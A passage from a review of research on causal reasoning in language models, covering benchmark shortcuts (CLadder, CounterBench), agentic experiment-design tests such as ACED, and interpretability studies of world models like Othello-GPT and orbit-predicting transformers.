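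Other patterns come from how CLadder's program works. In its "easy" questions, the causal effects in a given story nearly always have the same direction, so recognising the story is often enough to answer correctly. For questions about collider bias, the answer depends only on the wording. An example is whether a correlation between full tanks and flat batteries among cars that fail to start means that fuel affects the battery. The answer is always no when the wording is "does it affect" and always yes when it is "does it not affect".

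Language models can learn surface patterns quickly. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on CLadder, which the models had probably not seen before. The models initially scored 52% to 64%. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 training examples and 94% after 16,000. The small models improved about as fast as the large ones, which Clarke and colleagues take as a sign that the models were learning surface patterns.

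### Have the best models learned the patterns?

Clarke and colleagues conclude that commercial models most likely scored high because they saw CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns. Copies of the questions are widespread online, and other researchers found in 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes produced CLadder-style text unprompted.

To test this explanation, Clarke and colleagues removed information that a causal calculation needs. When they deleted the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

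These results could have other explanations. A reader can often work out the usual graph from the rest of the question. If a question about the hospital gives the share of severe patients who get the treatment and the recovery rate for each combination of severity and treatment, most people would assume that severity influences treatment and that both influence recovery. When the probabilities are missing, a model that has to answer yes or no can still make an informed guess from the story, but those guesses don't show how it answers when it has the numbers.

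Clarke and colleagues also deleted one token at a time from questions that asked GPT-5.2 how likely something is overall. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered accuracy from 100% to about 0% over 100 attempts. On a nearly identical question, accuracy was only 8%, and many deletions raised it to almost 100%. This is strong evidence that the model's answers to those questions did not come from a reliable calculation. That conclusion may not apply to the same model with reasoning switched on, which answered 99% of such questions correctly.

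The scores for different types of question are more informative than the totals. The last column of the table covers counterfactual questions about systems with fixed rules and no randomness.

| Model | All questions | Average effect | Collider bias | Counterfactual, fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 74.9% | 55.6% | 52.1% |
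| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | 98.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 75.6% | 94.4% | 56.9% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91.7% | 99.6% | 58.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 81.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), with reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

High scores on questions about average effects are weak evidence of causal reasoning. Even the four open models scored 80% to 97% on those questions before any training on CLadder, so comparing the first two numbers given may just be an obvious approach.

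The other two columns are harder to explain if the models had learned CLadder's patterns. Collider-bias questions have the simplest pattern, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning got only 59% of them right. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, the random forest did no better than guessing, while the three reasoning models scored 89% to 94%. GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored 94% to 95% on each of four older sets of CLadder questions, including one with nonsense words, one with causal relations that contradict common sense, and one that reverses the usual direction of effects. GPT-5.5 therefore can't have relied much on recognising the stories.

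The study shows that a high total score on CLadder is not good evidence of causal reasoning, because a program with no causal knowledge can achieve one. Its explanation for reasoning models' high scores is less convincing, because these models may well be doing the calculations, at least for some types of question.

### CounterBench and the effect of the prompt

If the models could reason causally, they should also do well on similar tests. Clarke and colleagues tried CounterBench (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions about made-up systems. One question, slightly shortened, gives events nonsense names. Druk happens if Nuv does, and Plog happens if Druk does not. Plog leads to Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which leads to Yurd, and Yurd leads to Wrox. The task is to work out whether Wrox would happen without Nuv.

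In an example from Chen and colleagues, without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. The correct answer is yes, but a language model answered no because it lost track of the word "not" in the rule for Plog.

All the commercial models in the October 2026 study scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9%, or 50.3% with reasoning. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not generalise.

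Other results for the same test are very different. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% on CounterBench. The five other models tested scored between 76.7% (Qwen3-Max) and 85.7% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

The prompt probably explains much of the difference. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, which keeps a model from working through the rules step by step. In earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, from 2025, GPT-4o scored 52.8% with an ordinary prompt and DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.9%. When prompted to list the rules, apply the change, work forward and check the result, they scored 89.4% and 91.8%. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, and took four hours.

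GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%, which is hard to attribute to the prompt because a reasoning model can work through the steps before giving its one-word answer. Nobody has yet explained this score, and it is weak evidence against causal reasoning as long as the same model scores over 80% elsewhere.

CounterBench also has surface patterns. A random forest scored 79.1% on it, about as much as some of the language models that Wang and colleagues tested, so a score of 80% is not strong evidence of reasoning either. The effect of the step-by-step prompt is better evidence, because the surface patterns were the same with both prompts.

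### Open-ended questions and data analysis

The tests so far state all the rules and have one correct answer, like logic puzzles. Wang and colleagues' test, WhatIfBench, has 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Another language model, GPT-5.4, grades whether each answer spells out its causal links and covers the points a good answer should include. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1%. The most common fault in weak answers was a missing link between a cause and its supposed consequence. A step-by-step prompt for causal questions raised GPT-5.5's score by less than 3 points. The scores measure how well an answer is explained, not whether it is true, which nobody can check for a question like the one about smartphones.

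A 2025 benchmark by Jin Du and colleagues covers mistakes that human analysts also make, such as survivorship bias. This is the error of studying only the cases that remain, such as judging a drug by the patients who were well enough to return for a check-up. According to Clarke and colleagues, Du's team found that models' conclusions changed with the variables' labels, which suggests that the models relied partly on prior knowledge of the subject.

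*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) combines causal questions with practical data analysis. Its program generates a new SCM, produces a table of data from it, and has a language model write a story that fits the causal graph. The model under test reads the story and writes code to analyse the data, but it can't run experiments. Results stayed stable when only the story and variable names changed, which suggests that models were not simply recalling familiar facts. However, the program is public, so future models could learn its patterns.

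Some questions cannot be answered, and the correct response is to say so. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion, and unmeasured soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, but the effect of irrigation on erosion still cannot be identified without further assumptions.

All twelve models recovered the graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed much more in judging whether an effect was identifiable. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when the graph did not support this, usually because there was an instrument. Models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

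The table shows results for 97 tasks from the harder of two exams. These tasks required models to give a yes-or-no type of answer or decline to answer. Each model took the exam three times.

| Model | Correct at least once | Correct all three times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.8% | 81.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 89.7% | 68.0% |
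| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75.3% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 could solve nearly as many of these tasks as GPT-6 Astra, but did so much less reliably. Every model was also overconfident in its numerical estimates. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the estimate was accurate but the interval was too narrow.

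These results fall between the two extremes in the dispute. Some models can recover the graph of a newly generated system and estimate its effects, which they could not do by only reciting causal facts. But even the best models still make mistakes about what the data can show, which is the central question of causal inference.

### Does training on causal problems transfer?

Programs can generate causal problems and their answers, so developers can use these problems to train models as well as to test them. The earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether what models learn this way carries over to new problems. In 2023, models trained on Corr2Cause failed when the wording changed. In 2026, the four open models that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder improved on CounterBench, from about 50% to between 59% and 72% after 4,000 examples. Because the random forest scored 79%, this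 improvement could also come from surface patterns that the two tests share. Another 2026 study, by Junqi Chen and colleagues, found large gains from training on problems generated from SCMs, but according to Clarke and colleagues, it didn't examine whether the gains came from reasoning or shortcuts.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses training problems designed to make shortcuts harder. A language model writes an SCM as a computer program, adding one variable at a time. Running the program gives the correct answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals. The variables have meaningless four-letter names, and the model being trained usually has to predict the value of every variable, so it gains little from guessing one of them. Some problems present the SCM as code, and others translate it into ordinary language.

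Astorga and colleagues found that training on programs with meaningless variables improved causal reasoning about medical systems the model had not seen, and about systems described in words. The improvement also carried over to tests that other researchers had built. This transfer is better evidence of a general skill than a higher score on the test a model trained for. Trained models also outperformed larger untrained ones from the same family, and a model could improve by training on structural causal models it had written itself.

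The method can also turn existing medical knowledge into training problems, but the translation is often wrong. Qwen2.5-7B correctly converted a standard stroke severity scale into a program in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once. Training on a faulty program would teach a model to reason correctly from false medical rules.

All of these problems give the model the complete SCM, so they train it to work out the consequences of known rules, which the best models already do fairly well. They do not train it to notice when the available information leaves an effect undetermined, as in the irrigation example. Training that skill would require including problems with missing information and rewarding the model for declining to answer.

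## Can AI agents run experiments and act on what they find?

The training problems in the previous section state every rule of the system. An engineer whose greenhouse has started to yield less doesn't know all the rules, and has to run experiments to find out which of many settings caused the drop. Researchers now test language models on problems like this. The model works as an agent, which means it chooses an action, such as running an experiment or a program, and sees the result before choosing the next one.

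*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) introduces two such tests. In the repair test, the agent has to work out what to investigate. In the question test, the agent gets a causal question and only has to collect evidence and answer it.

### How the repair test works

Chen and colleagues give an agent a production system whose output has fallen. The agent can run up to 15 experiments to find the cause, and must then recommend a fix. Each version of the problem, called a world, has about 25 controls and 26 signals that the agent can measure. A hidden SCM determines the result of every experiment, so the researchers can calculate how well any fix would work, including fixes the agent never tried.

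In one world, a greenhouse waters its plants about 12 times a day, although the best rate is 25.6. The plants develop a nutrient problem that damages their leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause, and three other controls lower the yield at high doses. Soil moisture and canopy temperature correlate with the yield, but only because all three depend on a hidden difference between groups of plants. Correcting the watering raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

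The names in each world are realistic, but the program assigns the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little. The agent can measure 400 units without changing their settings, or set any combination of controls on 400 new ones. Before each action it sees only the latest result and its own notes, but it can write code to analyse all the data collected so far.

The score for the fix is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

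benefit = (output with the agent's fix − output with no fix) / (output with the best fix − output with no fix)

The fix passes if this is at least 0.9. If correcting the watering were the best possible fix for the greenhouse, the agent's recommendation would have to raise the yield to at least 1,005 grams.

The agent must also explain the problem. It names a signal that tracks the hidden cause, lists the misleading signals that are only correlated with the output, and says whether each control that acts on the cause raises or lowers the output. The explanation passes if the average score across these items is at least 0.8. In a world with one such control, an agent that misses one of two misleading signals but gets everything else right scores (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83 and passes. If its only mistake is naming the wrong signal for the hidden cause, it scores 0.67 and fails.

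### Repairing a system and answering a question

GPT-6 Astra passed on both the fix and the explanation in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. These figures come from 54 worlds, and the three leading models' scores are averages of three runs. Scores varied a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% on the same worlds.

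Strong models did far better on the question test. Nine of 17 models correctly answered at least 96% of the simpler questions, such as whether one variable affects another. Harder questions asked for all the causes of a variable, or for a treatment that helps without harming a protected outcome. The best agents scored 90% to 94% on these, while models that answered without collecting data scored 38% to 58% on a larger set of similar tasks.

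The two tests also rank the models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at answering questions but repaired almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored only 41% to 77% on the harder questions, depending on how the researchers organised its work. The question test allows four turns, so some of its scores may reflect how efficiently a model uses its turns.

### Two causes at once

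Each world in the repair test has one of nine causal structures. The table shows how often the recommended fix worked, whether or not the explanation was right.

| What makes the problem hard | What works | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signal correlates with output through a confounder | Change the setting further upstream | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| The records leave out some cases | Compare interventions, not records | 56% | 50% | 58% |
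| The records suggest the wrong direction | Move the control the opposite way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | Find that setting and its dose | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control changes the reported output but not the true output | Ignore that control | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Both too little and too much are bad | Search for the dose in between | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly together | Combine them | 61% | 50% | 3% |
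| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | Fix both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps some units and harms others | Treat only the right units, and fix a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 worlds of each kind. The GPT-6 models attempted six worlds three times each, so a score of 6% means one success in 18.

When two independent causes each account for half of the loss, fixing one brings a clear improvement but only half the possible benefit, so an agent that stops there fails. The agent could keep the first fix in place and look for a second, without searching all 300 possible pairs of 25 controls. But agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes.

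The last structure is also harder because a treatment's average effect can be zero, for example when it raises output by 10 in half of the units and lowers it by 10 in the rest. The agent has to notice that the effect depends on a measurable signal, and still look for the other cause. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly which units to treat in three worlds, but left out the second fix each time.

### Where investigations stop

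Chen and colleagues could grade every experiment as if it were the agent's final recommendation, to see how far each investigation got. The table gives the share of worlds in which a model reached each stage during its first run. A "true control" is a control that acts on the cause.

| Model | Tested a true control on its own | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
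|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35% | 31% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Most open-weight models tested a true control on its own in fewer than half of the worlds. The GPT-6 models nearly always did, but then often failed to find the right dose or add a second control. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation of why they worked.

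Some failures come from the test's restrictions. When models could see their whole history instead of just their notes, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%, but GPT-6.1 Sol's did not improve. Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate from 17% to 30%.

### A script that does nearly as well

A short, fixed procedure found a working fix in almost as many worlds as the best agent did. It takes one batch of measurements and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. On the full test set of 540 worlds, it succeeded in 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5.

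The procedure uses correlation only to choose what to test, and uses experiments to find out which controls work and in which direction. It has some advantages over the agents, since it keeps all its data in memory and never has to describe an experiment in words. But it explains the problem poorly, and it never repaired a world with two independent causes or a hidden subgroup. Still, it repaired many of the worlds that the agents failed to repair, so the 15 experiments were enough for those worlds.

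OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since this study, so its scores don't show the limit of what current models can do. Neither the script nor the earlier models could repair the worlds with two causes, so testing newer models on those worlds would be more informative.

### Comparing agents with people

Psychologists study a simpler version of this task with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The machine may need only one blicket (an "any" rule) or every blicket (an "all" rule). In earlier experiments, preschool children inferred "all" rules from suitable evidence more readily than adults did. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which language agents had the same bias towards "any" rules as adults.

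Those adults had only watched a fixed series of tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults choose their own tests of four objects and gave six language models the same task. The table shows how often the adults and the models identified both the rule and the right objects.

| | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
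| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

"All" rules are harder because early tests rule out fewer possible explanations. Four objects and two rules give 32 explanations. Testing one object by itself leaves about nine if the machine lights and about 23 if it doesn't. When an "all" rule involves two blickets, no single object will light the machine.

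Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models still lag behind the best human explorers. But they define the best humans as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, and needed about as many tests in the "all" games that each solved (10.4 for GPT-5 and 11.2 for adults).

People did better when they ran tests they had chosen. Under the "all" rule, 69% of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. Only 12% succeeded when they proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead.

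### Right answers from the wrong model

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly tests whether language models that predict well have also found the correct causal graph. An agent studies crystals whose properties follow a hidden SCM, then predicts the frequency of a new crystal. With six variables and only observational records, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graph scored 0.47, where 1 is perfect. A good equation for the frequency is enough to predict it, even if the arrows among the other variables are wrong. When the model had fewer records but could also run its own experiments, it predicted correctly 80% of the time and its graph scored 0.80.

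The agents often stopped too early. They used only about half of the permitted experiments, whether or not they succeeded, and failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. In tests of GPT-5 mini with four variables, making the agent check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, also found that agents could repair a system without correctly diagnosing it. Each agent investigates an artificial organism with a network of 20 genes and one fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. After up to 31 experiments, the agent has to name the fault and then restore the organism's healthy traits. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them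 and Sonnet 35%.

For example, suppose gene A switches on gene B, which raises some trait, and the trait is too high because one of the two genes is stuck on. If blocking a gene works even when it is stuck, blocking B lowers the trait whichever gene is at fault, but blocking A lowers it only if A is at fault. An agent that blocks B therefore treats the problem without learning which gene caused it.

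The agents usually had the evidence they needed. When several faults could explain the first symptoms and experiments could tell them apart, 91% of sessions included at least one experiment that helped distinguish the faults. The agents diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. One agent ran three experiments that all counted against gene G008, ran 14 more, and then named G008 as the fault.

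Successful agents had usually pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down. Agents made the correct diagnosis in 71% of sessions where they did this and in 4% of sessions where they pushed it only one way. This doesn't show that testing both ways helped, because an agent that already suspects the right gene has more reason to test it thoroughly. A script that tested every gene in both directions diagnosed 10% of the organisms.

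### Designing a study of a real policy

All these tests use invented systems in which experiments are easy to run. Social scientists often can't experiment, and have to find a situation in which a policy affected some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns 744 published studies into tests of this skill. The model gets a description of a policy, such as a tax cut, and the aim of the research, but no causal graph. It then has to propose a method, the variables to measure, the assumptions the method needs and ways to check those assumptions.

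The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 and chose the right type of statistical model in 49.3% of cases. Dividing the work among several specialised agents improved scores by up to 25.1%. However, answers are graded against the design in the published study, and the effect of a tax cut can often be estimated in more than one defensible way. A low score can therefore mean that a model chose a different method that was not necessarily worse.

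### Does it help to supply the causal model?

If agents have trouble finding causal structure, their designers could provide it. Song and Cai (2026) tried this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, using agents that work across several software services, such as ordering, payment, inventory and shipping. In the logs, payment might always come before shipment. Payment may authorise the shipment, it may reserve stock that then allows the shipment, or something unrecorded may trigger both. In the last case, an agent could not release a parcel by making a payment.

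Such mistakes add up in long plans. If an agent has a 6% chance of getting each link between services wrong, a plan that crosses nine links has a 43% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.94⁹).

Song and Cai compared agents that had only records of past behaviour with agents that also received a list of causal links, either the ones their method had discovered or the true ones. In a test built from calls to software tools, agents succeeded in 3.6% of runs without a list, 4.6% with the discovered links and 5.7% with the true links. They consider this their clearest evidence that causal information helps. But there were 582 runs in total, so if each condition had a third of them, the agents succeeded 7, 9 and 11 times. Chance could easily produce such a difference.

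In a simulated household described in text, the accuracy of the list hardly seemed to matter. As the share of correct links rose from none to all, the success rates were 30%, 45%, 20%, 35% and 40%. Song and Cai conclude that agents often ignore a bare list of links. In customer-service tasks for a shop, the lists alone made performance worse, but both helped once the researchers added a short instruction to stay focused on the customer's main goal. The instruction did not help agents without a list, which suggests that it worked by making agents with a list use the causal information. These experiments were small, and most were run only once, with margins of error of up to 21 percentage points.

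Agents may also need more than a list of links, because choosing between two explanations requires working out what each one predicts for a given experiment. Gogleva and colleagues tested this step separately by giving seven models the complete record of an investigation and two possible faults. The models picked the right fault 51% to 74% of the time from the record alone, and 88% to 100% of the time when it also stated what each fault would predict for every experiment.

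## Do trained networks contain a causal model that can be found by looking inside?

The theorems in the earlier sections show that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices alone. Researchers can also look at a network's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. A network is in one respect easier to study than a hospital, because researchers can record every activation and set any of them to any value. But "finding a world model" can mean either finding that a network uses some piece of information or finding that it can predict the effects of interventions in the world.

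Suppose a network learns from the hospital's records to predict recovery from treatment alone, and one activation stores whether the patient got the treatment. If we change that activation from "untreated" to "treated", the predicted chance of recovery falls from 70% to 58%. This shows that the network uses the activation, but the network is still wrong about the treatment, which actually helps patients. Because we intervened only on the network, we learned how it makes its predictions but not how the treatment affects patients.

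### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

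Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represents the board by training probes to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. A probe is a small separate model that takes a network's activations as input and predicts something from them. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified 26%.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that probes could also read the board from a single-layer network, but editing that network's representation of the board did not change the predicted moves in the way it should have.

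In Othello-GPT, the edits did work. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared its new top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that cannot arise in play, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the legal moves for those boards, because no game in its training data reached them.

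These probes had to be non-linear, because linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that these linear probes failed because the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can convert one description into the other. Linear probes that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc's colour in the network's representation of the board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position.

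The network also has ways to predict legal moves without using its complete internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. The network may use shortcuts when few squares are empty, although editing the board still changed its predictions.

### Is a board a causal model?

*General agents contain world models* distinguishes a representation of the current state from a model that predicts the next state. By that standard, a representation of the current Othello board is not a world model. A causal model of Othello would also have to include how each move changes the board.

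There is some evidence that Othello-GPT also represents an effect of a move, the flipping of discs, and uses it to make predictions. Nanda and colleagues could read from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped. When they removed the signal for a flip, the network's predictions mostly matched the board on which that disc had kept its old colour, with 0.49 errors per position compared with 1.69 without the edit.

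Othello makes a causal model unusually easy to learn. The rules involve no chance, the moves determine the whole board, and the training games consisted of random moves. As in a randomised trial, no hidden factor influenced both the move and its result, so learning to predict the game was the same as learning the effects of moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. This extends the finding to larger networks but doesn't test it in settings with confounding.

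### Good directions from an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

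They therefore tested whether networks treat two routes to the same place alike. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and the start and end points of real taxi rides. One network learned from the shortest routes and another from random ones. Two partial routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination also have the same possible continuations. The "consistency" column below shows how well each network's output matched this rule, where 1 is perfect. For the last three columns, a program sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

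| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Consistency | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from the directions given by the network trained on random routes. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

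A detour is an intervention on the driver's action. The shortest-route training data contained no wasteful turns, so it violated the positivity condition for learning what such turns do. The random-route data contained all kinds of turns, and the network trained on it still produced valid routes 74% of the time when the program replaced three quarters of its turns. Othello showed the same pattern. A network trained on random games performed almost perfectly when the researchers forced moves on it, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

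Forcing detours on the network was a better test for a causal model than probing it. A probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time, but the network usually got lost when one in ten of its turns was replaced with a different one.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law of gravity. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where an undisturbed planet will go. Isaac Newton explained the orbits by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and the distance between them. Newton's law still predicts the planet's path correctly after an intervention knocks it off course and it no longer follows the old ellipse.

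Their transformer had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (where 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its force predictions were poor, even though a few examples should have been enough if it already represented the masses and distances.

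The researchers also trained the network on more data from other solar systems, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions of the force's strength. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three did not include the distance. One of these made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

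Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained on Othello. They assigned each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on 100 examples. When different games reached the same board, a transformer that had already learned to predict legal moves was no better at giving them the same label than one without that training. The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The earlier edits still show that Othello-GPT uses the board for the task it was trained on, but this result suggests that a network may not use the same representation to learn something new.

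In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure on orbits largely to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates instead, and varied how many past positions each could use. The table shows how accurately linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from these networks.

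| Past positions available | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more past positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of noise. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour the model that would fail after an intervention.

The result for two positions is weaker evidence of a discovery than it looks. Liu and colleagues kept the strength of the sun's gravity the same in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. If the sun's mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough to work out the force. The evidence also comes from probes, and a stronger test would edit the represented force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

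### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

All the experiments so far tested for particular quantities, such as discs or forces, whereas causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the whole calculation. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) treat both the network and a simple algorithm as causal models. They ask whether interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as interventions on corresponding parts of the network.

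Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first calculates x + y and then adds z. To test whether a certain group of activations holds x + y, we run the network on two sets of numbers, say (1, 2, 3) and (4, 7, 9). We then run it on the first set again, but replace that group of activations with their values from the second run. This is called an interchange intervention. If the activations hold x + y, the network should now calculate 4 + 7 + 3 = 14. Other hypotheses predict other results:

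| What the activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 14 |
| x + z | 15 |
| y + z | 17 |
| x only | 9 |
| x + y + z | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

One swap is not enough, because different hypotheses can predict the same number. With (4, 5, 6) as the second set, the first three rows would all give 12. So researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This share is called interchange intervention accuracy.

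Real networks often match an algorithm only partly. Geiger and colleagues studied two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The one that was 88% accurate had part of the structure of a logical algorithm for the task, while the one that was 46% accurate had none. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) also uses the sum of three numbers to show the problems of partial matches, this time in the language model GPT-2 small.

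A match would show how the network calculates its answer, but not whether that answer is right about the world. The network trained on the hospital's records could match a simple algorithm perfectly and still be wrong about the treatment.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

A network may spread x + y over many activations instead of storing it in a separate group, just as r + b and r − b spread the position of the red block over two numbers. Researchers therefore learn a mapping from the activations to separate variables, make the swap there, and convert the result back. They usually restrict the mapping to linear functions, though the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

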